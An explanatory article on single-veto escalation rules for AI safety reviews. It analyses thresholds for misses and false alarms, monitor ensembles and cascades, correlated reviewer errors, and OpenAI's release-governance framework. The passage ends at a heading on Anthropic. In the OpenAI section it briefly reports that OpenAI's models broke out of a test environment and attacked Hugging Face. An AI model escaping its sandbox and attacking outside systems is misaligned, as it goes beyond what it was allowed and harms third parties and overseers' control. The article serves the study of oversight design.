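# Single-Veto Escalation Rules in AI Safety Decisions

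## What is a single-veto escalation rule?

A single-veto escalation rule is a procedure for group safety decisions that sends a case to a slower, more thorough review as soon as any one reviewer doubts that the case is safe. Other rules require more reviewers to object, usually a majority or some larger share. AI companies have to choose between such rules whenever several people or automated systems judge the same model or action.

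Suppose a company has a new model ready for release and asks five reviewers to go through the test results. Four are satisfied, but the fifth has read the transcripts of the biology tests and thinks the testers gave up too early, so the model might be able to help someone make a pathogen. Under a single-veto rule, this one doubt delays the release while a specialist team repeats the biology tests with more time. Under a majority rule it would take three doubtful reviewers to cause that delay, and under a four-of-five rule it would take four. Under either of those rules the release goes ahead on schedule, perhaps with the fifth reviewer's doubt recorded in the minutes.

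### The basic terms

A *reviewer* is a person or an automated system that judges whether a case is safe. The case here is a model release, but it could also be a test result or a single action by a model. A *flag* is a recorded doubt, like the fifth reviewer's. A *signoff* is a recorded agreement that the case may go ahead, and each of the other four reviewers has given one. A doubt that a reviewer mentions but never records is not a flag, so it doesn't count toward any threshold.

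*Escalation* means sending the model to the specialist team, and the *full review* is the work that team does. The specialists may well clear the model. The *escalation threshold* is the number of flags, k, needed from n reviewers to escalate a case. For this panel, the threshold is 1 of 5 under the single-veto rule, 3 of 5 under the majority rule, and 4 of 5 under the four-of-five rule, which is a supermajority rule.

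Nobody on the panel knows at the time whether the fifth reviewer is right. A *miss* occurs when the panel's rule lets a dangerous model through without a full review, and a *false alarm* occurs when the rule escalates a safe one. Both terms describe only the first step. If a specialist team examines a dangerous model and wrongly clears it, that is an error in the full review, which no choice of k would have prevented.

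The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are dangerous. If the panel reviews a hundred models and two are dangerous, the base rate is 2%, and escalating any of the other 98 is a false alarm. For the same set of flags, a lower threshold escalates every case that a higher one would, and may escalate more. How many more, and whether they are dangerous, depends on how good the reviewers are and whether they tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

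### Escalating, blocking and advising

The fifth reviewer can make the company look again, but the specialists may then clear the model even if that reviewer still objects. This is less power than the word "veto" suggests, since an ordinary veto stops an official action. In the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, for example, from the mid-17th century to the late 18th, any single member could end the session and void whatever it had already passed.

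A reviewer may only be able to give advice, which the person in charge of the release can ignore, or may have the power to force a closer look or to block the release for good. These roles can look alike from outside, since in each case someone has "raised a concern", but they have different effects when everyone else disagrees with the reviewer. An adviser's objection then changes nothing, while a reviewer with the power to escalate gets a full review and one with the power to block gets the final say.

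American law on animal research contains all three powers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* (2024), a committee at each research facility reviews proposed studies on animals. Any member can require the full committee to review a study by asking for it. If nobody asks, the chairman picks at least one qualified member, who may approve the study without a meeting. If a member does ask, the study needs approval from a majority of the quorum at a convened meeting. The smallest permissible committee has three members, so one member can force a meeting and still be outvoted two to one.

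The power to block a study belongs to the committee as a body. Officials of the facility may reject a study the committee has approved, but they may not approve one it has not. The committee may invite consultants in on complex issues, but they can only advise and have no vote unless they are also members.

*Guidance to IACUCs Regarding Use of Designated Member Review* (2009), which the US National Institutes of Health issued for institutions under its animal-welfare policy, gives the member handling the short review three options: approve the study, require changes, or refer it to the full committee. The member cannot reject the study, so a lone reviewer's "no" can only escalate the decision. A single-veto escalation rule is designed entirely around this feature.

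If a release has to wait for the full review, a flag that escalates the decision also blocks the release until the review ends. If the rule sets no time limit on that review, the objector has something closer to a real veto than the rule's wording suggests.

### "Everyone must approve" and "anyone may object"

Some procedures require every reviewer to approve a case before it can skip the full review, and others let any reviewer send it to the full review by objecting, but these are the same rule. If a release has five reviewers, it skips the full review only when all five are satisfied, so any one of them can escalate it by withholding a signoff or raising a flag.

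The same translation works for any threshold, provided each reviewer either flags or signs off. A case escalates once k reviewers flag it, so it avoids escalation only when at least n − k + 1 of them sign off. For the panel of five:

| Rule | Flags that trigger full review | Signoffs that let the release go ahead | Result with one flag | Result with three flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-veto | 1 | 5 | Full review | Full review |
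| Majority | 3 | 3 | Release | Full review |
| Four-of-five | 4 | 2 | Release | Release |

The bottom row is easy to misread. It requires a supermajority to object, so two satisfied reviewers out of five are enough to get the model released. A supermajority rule is cautious when it applies to approvals: if a company required four signoffs out of five, two objections would trigger escalation. Anyone reading a written procedure has to check whether it counts approvals or objections.

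The two wordings do differ when a reviewer says nothing. If the fifth reviewer is on holiday, the release has to wait under "everyone must approve" but can go ahead under "anyone may object". The NIH guidance treats silence as consent only after every member has had the opportunity to request a full review. The short review is then open "if, and only if, no member requests" a full one. When the chair assigns a study to several designated reviewers, however, the guidance follows the "everyone must approve" wording and requires them to be unanimous.

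### Ensembles and cascades

The reviewers discussed so far judge the same case in parallel. Automated reviewers are called *monitors*, and a group of them working this way is an *ensemble*. A monitor reads a model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity. An ensemble must combine its monitors' judgments into one, and one way is to compare the number of flags with a threshold k.

Another option is to average the monitors' scores, which can lead to a different decision. Suppose two equally weighted monitors score cases from −10 (surely harmless) to +10 (surely harmful), and the system escalates any case with an average above zero. If one monitor gives a case +4 and the other gives it −6, the average is −1 and the system does not escalate it. If either monitor could flag a case on its own with any score above zero, the +4 would have sent this case to full review. An ensemble is therefore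 not necessarily a single-veto system, even when every monitor's score counts.

In a *cascade*, the monitors run in sequence. The first uses little compute and checks everything, passing only the suspicious cases to a more thorough monitor that uses more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at the AI company Anthropic that guards against attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help. The first stage can flag more freely because a flag there leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

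The weakness of this arrangement is that a dangerous case the first monitor passes never reaches the second. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, describes a cascade whose first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A language model, which takes more compute to run, examines a case only if the probe's score is inconclusive, meaning that it falls between two thresholds.

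Many real systems combine the two arrangements. In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe scores every exchange and escalates the suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The system then averages the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, so the second stage of the cascade is an ensemble. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a longer series of layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

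The panel of five is also a combination. The reviewers form an ensemble with a threshold of one, and the specialist team is the second stage of a short cascade.

### Two older relatives

On a Toyota assembly line, any worker who notices something wrong can pull a cord. The pull is first a call for help, although Toyota describes it as the operator stopping the line. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that the cord lights a numbered lamp on a signboard, a supervisor hurries over, and the line keeps running to the next "fixed position", the point where one complete job ends. When a reader of Toyota UK's *Andon* asked whether the cord stops the line or merely alerts someone, the company replied that both were correct, since the line stops if the team leader cannot solve the problem in time.

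Like the single-veto rule, the cord lets one person act without a colleague's agreement. But there is no panel, since the worker judges the work at one station, and the cord does not settle a disagreement among people who have all examined the same car. An unsolved problem also stops everyone's work, whereas an escalated model release holds up only that release.

The US Supreme Court chooses most of its own cases, and under an unwritten practice called the "rule of four," it agrees to hear a case when four of the nine justices want to. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Supreme Court's Rule of Four*, justices described the practice to Congress in the hearings that led to the Judiciary Act of 1925, and their testimony suggested that its purpose was to set a lower bar for giving a case fuller consideration than for winning it. Justice Willis Van Devanter told Congress that taking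 a case meant only that the Court had found "probable cause for a full consideration" of it.

Four of the nine justices can thus force a full hearing while a majority keeps the decision, as in an escalation rule. But a single-veto rule requires only one vote, and the justices are choosing cases that deserve their time, not cases that may be dangerous. Amy Howe notes in an explainer for SCOTUSblog that four justices may also decline to take a case if they expect the full court to decide it in a way they disagree with. The same court has another practice that is closer to k = 1. U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures* mentions that one justice may in some circumstances grant a stay, an order that puts something such as an execution on hold, until the entire Court has reviewed the matter.

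The justices have also disagreed about whether a majority may dismiss a case that only a minority voted to hear. Justice William O. Douglas argued in 1952 that only those who had voted to take a case should be allowed to vote to dismiss it, because otherwise the other five could defeat the rule. Justice John Paul Stevens took the opposite view in *New York v. Uplinger* (1984), which the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed after oral argument although four justices wanted to decide it. He wrote that four justices can insist that the Court read the briefs, hear the argument and discuss the case, but that a better-informed majority may then dismiss it. Anyone who writes an escalation rule for AI must likewise decide how much of the full review a single flag guarantees.

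### Where the choice arises in AI safety

Three kinds of AI safety decision raise the question of how many objections should trigger escalation. One is the decision to release a model, as in the case of the five reviewers, where much depends on what a company's written procedures allow a lone objector to do. This decision can come up more than once for the same model, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards.

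Signoff after red-teaming is a narrower decision. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, and someone then decides whether the model can go ahead based on what they did and didn't find. In the remaining setting, a group of automated monitors reviews a model's individual exchanges or actions as it works, which are far too numerous for people to read.

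## How do misses and false alarms change with the number of objections required?

Requiring fewer objections reduces misses but increases false alarms. To calculate by how much, suppose each reviewer on the panel of five would flag a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the reviewers judge independently, meaning that once we know whether the model is dangerous, knowing one reviewer's verdict doesn't help predict another's. The numbers are illustrative, and the independence assumption matters more than any of them.

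### The formula and the five-reviewer panel

If each of n reviewers flags a case with probability p, the chance that exactly j of them flag it is C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j reviewers out of n. The chance of escalation under a threshold of k is the sum of those terms from j = k upwards:

P(at least k flags) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j = k, k + 1, …, n

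The formula gives the share of dangerous models that the panel escalates when p = 0.7, and the share of safe models it escalates when p = 0.1. When k = 1, a model avoids escalation only if no reviewer flags it. All five reviewers miss a dangerous model with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, so a single-veto rule escalates 99.8% of dangerous models. It also escalates 41% of safe models, because the probability that all five reviewers pass a safe model is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

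The last two columns below apply these chances to 1,000 models, again with a base rate of 2%.

| Flags needed (k) | Dangerous models escalated | Safe models escalated | Dangerous, out of 20 | Safe, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41.0% | 20.0 | 401 |
| 2 | 96.9% | 8.1% | 19.4 | 80 |
| 3 (majority) | 83.7% | 0.9% | 16.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 52.8% | 0.05% | 10.6 | 0.5 |

Under the single-veto rule, fewer than one in twenty escalated models is dangerous, so the specialist team spends nearly all its time clearing safe models. Under the majority rule, two thirds of the escalated models are dangerous, but three of the 20 dangerous ones never reach the specialists. Requiring two flags instead of one (second row) spares about 320 safe models a full review and lets through about 0.5 more dangerous models per thousand. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed model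 could do.

### The best threshold

Bayes' rule converts the number of flags into a probability that the model is dangerous. If 2% of models are dangerous, the odds of danger start at 1 to 49. Each flag multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.1 = 7, and each signoff multiplies them by 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. One flag and four signoffs therefore give odds of 1/49 × 7 × 1/81 = 1/567, or a 1 in 568 chance that the model is dangerous.

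That is much lower than the 1 in 50 chance before anyone had looked at the model. The four signoffs outweigh the flag, so a lone objector in this example is nearly always wrong. The argument for heeding the objection anyway depends on how much is at stake.

A full review is worthwhile when the chance of danger, multiplied by the loss the review would prevent, exceeds the burden of the review. We assume for now that a full review catches every danger and so prevents the whole loss from a miss. We measure that loss as a multiple of the burden of one full review.

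| Flags out of five | Chance that the model is dangerous | Full review pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 11,908 | 11,908 full reviews |
| 1 | 1 in 568 | 568 full reviews |
| 2 | 1 in 28 | 28 full reviews |
| 3 | 44% | 2.3 full reviews |
| 4 | 94% | 1.06 full reviews |

The chance of danger rises with every flag, so if a full review is worthwhile at some number of flags, it is also worthwhile at any higher number. The best rule is therefore a threshold, which the last column shows. The single-veto rule is best when a miss is between about 568 and 11,900 times as bad as a full review. Requiring two flags is best between 28 and 568 times, and requiring a majority is best between 2.3 and 28 times. Above 11,900 times, every model should get a full review whether or not anyone flags it.

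If a full review costs $100,000, the single-veto rule has the lowest total cost when a miss costs between about $57 million and $1.2 billion. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 full reviews, reviews and misses over 1,000 models together cost the equivalent of 470 full reviews under k = 1, 715 under k = 2 and about 3,290 under majority rule. Fully reviewing every model would cost the equivalent of 1,000.

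In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) analyzed this kind of trade-off for committees that accept or reject investment projects. Their k counts approvals, so a single-veto rule corresponds to their unanimous committee. They assume equally skilled members who judge independently and report only yes or no, and they prove that profit has a single peak as the required number of approvals changes. For the panel of five, their condition for requiring unanimity is that accepting a bad project loses more than 567 times what accepting a good one gains. This threshold differs by one from the boundary in the table because a full review carries some loss even when the model is dangerous.

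Sah and Stiglitz also prove that a committee should require more approvals when more of the projects it sees are bad. Likewise, when dangerous cases are more common, fewer flags should be needed to trigger a full review. The effect is large. If only one case in 10,000 is dangerous, as could easily be true of the individual exchanges that automated monitors read, one flag out of five justifies a full review only if a miss is at least about 116,000 times as bad as a full review. That ratio could be reasonable for a monitor, whose full review may take a few seconds of computing, but it would be hard to justify if the review required a team of specialists.

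A single-flag rule raises more false alarms but can require fewer reviews, because reviewers can work in sequence and stop at the first flag. Sah and Stiglitz call this kind of arrangement, in which a project goes on to the next level only if the one below approves it, a hierarchy. It accepts the same projects as a unanimous committee, but with fewer evaluations. In the example, a safe model would need 4.1 reviewers on average instead of five, and a dangerous one 1.4. However, working in sequence takes longer than voting at once, and a panel that stops at the first flag doesn't learn whether another reviewer would also have flagged the model.

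### Larger panels

The oldest result about group judgement, Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, seems to favour majorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for voters who are right or wrong independently of one another and who each have the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that a majority is right then rises with the size of the group, counting only odd sizes, and approaches certainty. It can rise quickly. In *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (1983), Grofman, Owen and Feld give the example of thirteen voters who are each right 80% of the time and whose majority is right more than 99% of the time.

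The theorem concerns only majority voting. Under a single-veto rule, a larger panel catches more dangerous models but also escalates more safe ones, because each added reviewer is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the company triples its panel to 15 reviewers of the same quality. A majority rule, which requires eight objections, escalates 95% of dangerous models, up from 84%, and about three in 100,000 safe models. With k = 1, the panel escalates practically every dangerous model, but also 79% of the safe ones.

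Condorcet's theorem counts right and wrong answers but doesn't weigh how bad each kind of error is, so it also doesn't show that a majority is the best threshold. If a miss is still 1,000 times as bad as a full review, the best threshold for 15 reviewers is five flags, fewer than the eight needed for a majority. That threshold catches 99.9% of dangerous models and raises false alarms on 1.3% of safe ones.

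With that weight on a miss, the best rule changes quickly with the size of the panel. One or two reviewers can't provide enough reassurance to skip a full review. The best threshold is one flag for panels of three, four or five, and two flags for panels of six, seven or eight. Using a normal approximation to the formula above, Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the best number of approvals rises as a committee grows, but by less than the number of members added. The best number of flags must therefore also rise by less than the number of members added. A company that adds reviewers for safety but leaves "any one objection" in its procedures may end up with a worse rule than it had before.

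*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* (2001) reaches a similar conclusion about the two extreme rules, one approval and unanimous approval. It measures how far a group's size can change before such a rule stops being the best one, and finds that organisations with either rule are usually using an inefficient one. In the example, the single-veto rule is still the best if the panel shrinks from five to three, but not if it grows from five to six.

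### Reviewers who are not equally good

Everyone on the panel has been equally skilled so far. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, drop that assumption and derive the rule with the highest expected payoff. Score each reviewer's verdict xᵢ as +1 for a flag and −1 for a signoff. If reviewer i is right with probability pᵢ, the best rule is to escalate when

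Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) xᵢ + ln(prior odds of danger) + ln(stakes ratio) > 0

where the stakes ratio compares the benefit of escalating a dangerous case with the benefit of not escalating a safe one. Reviewers thus get weights according to their skill: someone who is right 90% of the time counts about 2.6 times as much as someone who is right 70% of the time. With equally skilled reviewers the rule reduces to a threshold, and that threshold is a simple majority if the prior odds and the stakes cancel out. If those two terms together outweigh all the reviewers, the best decision ignores the panel, as happened above 11,900.

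The proof applies only to independent reviewers who are right equally often about dangerous and safe cases. The panel of five doesn't meet the second condition, because its members correctly judge 70% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule in a more general framework. *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007) gives the weights for reviewers whose two error rates differ. A reviewer's weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous and the factor for a signoff. For each member of the panel, that ratio is 7 divided by 1/3, which is 21.

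One of the five reviewers might instead be a biosecurity specialist who flags 95% of dangerous models and only 2% of safe ones. If only the specialist objects, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1 in 85. If only one of the others objects, it is about 1 in 3,700. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 full reviews, the specialist's objection alone should trigger a full review and a single colleague's should not, but two colleagues' objections should trigger one even if the specialist signs off. A single-veto rule would trigger a full review in all three cases.

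Weighting reviewers' votes is awkward in practice, because someone has to estimate each reviewer's error rates and defend the ranking to the people ranked. It may also improve accuracy only slightly. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give the example of a committee of five in which two members err 35% of the time and three err 20% of the time. The best weighted rule is right 90.2% of the time, and a simple majority 89.0%. They also prove that when every vote must count equally, there is always one best threshold, and it stays the best whether members report their opinions or vote strategically. That proof covers reviewers who form a yes-or-no opinion, and it fails once they can hold opinions with different degrees of confidence.

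Differences in skill also matter when a company assigns experts to several panels. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2016), in *The Unanimity Rule and Extremely Asymmetric Committees*, prove that if each panel requires unanimous approval, the best experts should sit together on the smallest panel, the next best on the next smallest, and so on. For three-member panels that decide by majority, putting the three best experts on one panel and the three worst on another is never the best arrangement. The theorem assumes that the two kinds of error are equally bad and equally likely to arise, so it is a poor guide where one miss is as bad as hundreds of unnecessary reviews. Still, it shows that an assignment that suits a majority rule may not suit a single-veto rule.

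### When the full review makes mistakes

Suppose the specialist team stops 95% of the dangerous models it examines and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones, regardless of how the panel voted. Under k = 1, the two stages together stop 0.998 × 0.95, or 94.8%, of dangerous models and block 0.41 × 0.05, or 2.0%, of safe ones.

If a single flag blocked release outright, the panel would stop 99.8% of dangerous models and 41% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the second stage prevents about 380 safe ones from being blocked but lets one more dangerous model through. This is the main arithmetical reason to let a lone objector escalate a decision but not block a release. Blocking by majority would wrongly stop fewer safe models (0.9%), but it would let through 16% of dangerous ones.

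An imperfect second stage also makes each escalation less worthwhile, because full review now averts only 95% of the expected loss and may block a safe model. If wrongly blocking a safe model costs the company as much as 20 full reviews, escalating a model with only one flag is worthwhile only when a miss costs at least about 1,200 full reviews, up from 568.

Sah and Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), the discussion-paper version of their 1986 article, compares two ways of arranging a pair of evaluators. In a "polyarchy" a project goes ahead if either evaluator accepts it, and in a "hierarchy" only if both do. They prove that a polyarchy accepts more of the good projects and more of the bad ones, provided the evaluators' error rates are the same in both systems. The two systems differ only over projects that one evaluator accepts and the other rejects, so the better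 system is the one that treats those projects correctly.

With two members on the release panel and a 2% base rate, one in every 22 models with a mixed review is dangerous. A polyarchy would release all 22, and a hierarchy would reject all 22. An escalation rule would send all 22 to full review to find out which one is dangerous.

Reviewers' error rates may change with the rule, though the arithmetic so far treats them as fixed. In a version of their model where evaluators choose how strict to be, Sah and Stiglitz find that evaluators set a lower bar for acceptance in a hierarchy, where someone else will also check the project. Reviewers under a single-veto rule are in a similar position, so they may flag less readily than they would if one approval could release the AI model.

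Suppose that each reviewer's chance of flagging falls from 0.7 to 0.5 for dangerous models and from 0.1 to 0.035 for safe ones. A single-veto panel would then escalate 96.9% of dangerous models and 16.3% of safe ones. If the reviewers instead kept their original flagging rates and escalation required two flags, the panel would also catch 96.9% of dangerous models, but with half the false alarms. When a single-veto rule produces too many escalations, requiring a second flag may therefore work better than asking every reviewer to be slower to object.

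### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Of the assumptions, independence is the one real panels are most likely to violate, even if reviewers never talk to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several common causes that can correlate votes even in a secret ballot, including shared evidence and a shared methodology. All five members of the release panel read the same test results. If the testers gave up too early on the biology tests, the results will reassure all five, and adding ten more reviewers who read the same results will not help.

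This problem also affects the jury theorem itself. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed every influence they share, including whether the evidence is misleading. But when the evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the conclusion that very large groups become infallible, but defends the more modest one that larger groups tend to do better.

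Even a little copying can make a large group no more accurate than its leader. Grofman and colleagues report a theorem by Guillermo Owen about groups in which each member follows an opinion leader with some fixed probability. If members are right 60% of the time when they think for themselves and follow the leader 20% of the time, only 48% of them can be expected to vote correctly when the leader is wrong. A large group deciding by majority will then be wrong too, so it is right only 60% of the time, as often as the leader.

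For the release panel, suppose that half the time all five reviewers share one judgement, perhaps because they all rely on the same summary, and that the other half of the time they judge independently. When they share a judgement the threshold is irrelevant, since there are either five flags or none, and the panel is as good as one reviewer. Averaging the two halves gives:

| Rule | Dangerous escalated, independent | Dangerous escalated, half shared | Safe escalated, independent | Safe escalated, half shared |
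|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-veto | 99.8% | 84.9% | 41.0% | 25.5% |
| Two flags | 96.9% | 83.5% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| Majority | 83.7% | 76.8% | 0.9% | 5.4% |

The single-veto rule loses most of its appeal because its miss rate rises from 0.24% to 15%, while the majority rule's rises from 16% to 23%. It still catches more than the majority rule, but compared with the two-flag rule, its miss rate is now less than 1.5 percentage points lower and it raises nearly three times as many false alarms.

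In this model, a lone flag can occur only when the reviewers judged independently, so the other four signoffs are independent too, whereas five signoffs may reflect one shared opinion. The chance of danger is still 1 in 568 after one flag, but it is now about 1 in 242 after none, so the AI models that nobody flagged are the more dangerous group. A threshold of one flag (k = 1) is therefore never best, however bad a miss is. A threshold of two is best when a miss is as bad as 28 to about 270 full reviews, and above that the company should review every AI model.

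This result depends on where the correlation comes from. Reviewers may also make the same mistakes because some dangers are harder to see than others. Suppose they again judge independently, but half of the dangerous models are obvious and the other half are subtle. Each reviewer flags an obvious one with probability 0.95 and a subtle one with probability 0.45, so the average is still 0.7. A majority rule now catches only 70% of dangerous models and a single veto catches 97.5%, a wider gap than under full independence. A lone flag is also stronger evidence of danger than before, because subtle dangers often draw only one flag. The chance of danger after a lone flag is 1 in 157, and the single-veto rule is best when one miss is as bad as about 157 to 1,150 full reviews.

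Knowing that reviewers' errors are correlated is therefore not enough to choose a threshold. A single veto is valuable when reviewers examine a hard case separately and one of them happens to see the problem. It is much less valuable when they all rely on the same summary, or when they are five copies of one monitor. Only measurement can show how much the errors of different AI monitors overlap, and on which cases.

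## Can one reviewer force closer scrutiny before a model is released?

OpenAI's published release procedure does not let one reviewer force closer scrutiny. Reviewers can recommend more testing, but the chief executive can release the model anyway. The nearest equivalent is a channel through which any employee can prompt an inquiry into whether the company has followed its own rules. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks in force at the end of 2025 did not let a lone dissenter force closer scrutiny either.

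### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with risks of "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and some systems that only its staff use. OpenAI defines High and Critical capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

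The review begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached one of those levels. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or recommend a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations.

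If the model needs safeguards, the group also receives a Safeguards Report. The report describes how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards cover each route to harm, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

OpenAI's deep dive and further evaluation already provide a full review, but only the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as a whole can request one. The framework gives the group no voting rule, and its chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG".

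Suppose the panel of five from the earlier example were the Safety Advisory Group, and the reviewer who doubted the biology tests were an ordinary member. That reviewer could argue for a deep dive, but if the chair was satisfied, the group would recommend release. The chair could ask for a deep dive even if the other four opposed it, and could refuse one even if they all wanted it.

Even then, the group has only made a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. It can also decide without the group's participation, because under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". The process therefore has no k in the k-of-n terms used so far, since even five flags out of five would not oblige OpenAI to carry out a full review.

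The filibuster clause guards against a member using an open-ended review to block a release. A deadline on deep dives would also have done this, while still letting one member demand one. OpenAI chose to keep the group advisory, and under the framework, the group should make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

OpenAI's commitment is firmer at the Critical level, where it undertakes to halt further development of a model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. But a lone reviewer can't make the finding about the model's capabilities that triggers the halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes Astra, the first model to reach this level. With the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

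### OpenAI's board and its employees

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review leadership's decisions and require leadership to report to it. Where necessary, the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. These are the only powers in the Preparedness Framework that rank above the chief executive's. But the framework doesn't require the committee to examine a release beforehand, or to take up a case because a member of the advisory group asks it to. A reversal could also come too late, because the board could not recall copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once OpenAI had published them.

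Ordinary employees have a right that looks more like k = 1. Any of them can raise a concern about a possible violation of the framework or about how OpenAI is carrying it out, and the company commits to tracking and appropriately investigating these reports. They can also ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. This gives people outside the group a chance to notice a problem that its members missed.

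The investigation is into whether OpenAI broke its rules, which is a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous, though the two can overlap. Under the framework, tests should approximate everything a capable adversary could get out of the model, so the reviewer who thought the biology testers gave up too early could report that they fell short of this standard. OpenAI would then have to look into the report, but the framework doesn't require it to hold the release in the meantime.

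OpenAI lets one executive approve a release, but it asks for more than one person's agreement in its security work. The framework calls for multi-person approval of changes to critical infrastructure, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists multi-party approval among the controls that protect the weights of unreleased models.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

The Frontier Governance Framework explains how OpenAI meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers some smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It doesn't detail who decides on a release, but refers readers back to the appendix that makes the chief executive the final decision-maker.

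OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A reviewer who later found that one of those conditions had occurred could cite it when objecting, rather than relying on a general unease.

The same framework describes a plan for responding to safety incidents. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from an employee's report, a customer's support ticket or a press inquiry, and staff then assess whether it qualifies as one. This resembles a single-flag procedure, since one person's report can be enough to start the process. But the plan responds to things that have gone wrong, and a doubt about a planned release might not qualify.

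When OpenAI (2026) announced this document in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That summer, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August OpenAI called the original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI still applied the framework's thresholds to Astra in September, while overhauling its safety rules.

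OpenAI began the overhaul by imposing its strictest security safeguards on work involving Astra or cyber models, and it paused many training and evaluation jobs until they met the new standard. It also announced clearer rules for when to escalate concerns, and said it would require a test of Astra's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) before using the model more widely inside the company.

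A compulsory test is like an escalation threshold of zero, because it happens even if every reviewer is satisfied. In the five-reviewer example, reviewing everything was the best policy when a miss was more than about 11,900 times as bad as a full review. That ratio is plausible for a model with Astra's abilities. A compulsory test also means that no individual has to object. But people can still disagree about what the results mean, and requiring the test doesn't by itself settle who decides whether the model has passed.

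OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and is still working on a framework for them. In November, OpenAI described one review that a model must go through before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

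Safety cases could give a lone reviewer more influence without any change in voting rules. If an argument for release depends on four claims, a reviewer can defeat it by showing that one of them is false or unsupported, which is easier than persuading a committee that the model as a whole is dangerous. This would work only if the company treated the refutation as a reason to stop, and under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive could accept the risk instead.

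### The dispute over the Preparedness team

How OpenAI now organises the people who assess catastrophic risks is also unclear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost their job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share offering.

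OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web had published Constantin's article without first asking OpenAI for comment. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The two sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. The point they agree on may matter more for escalation. Lone objections deserve the most weight when they come from specialists who each know one subject, as the biosecurity example showed. But if the specialists all report to one person, a specialist's doubt may have to get past that person before it reaches the advisory group. Constantin also worries that no single team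 now looks at all the risks together. If so, it might be unclear who is responsible for a danger that spans two subjects.

### Anthropic

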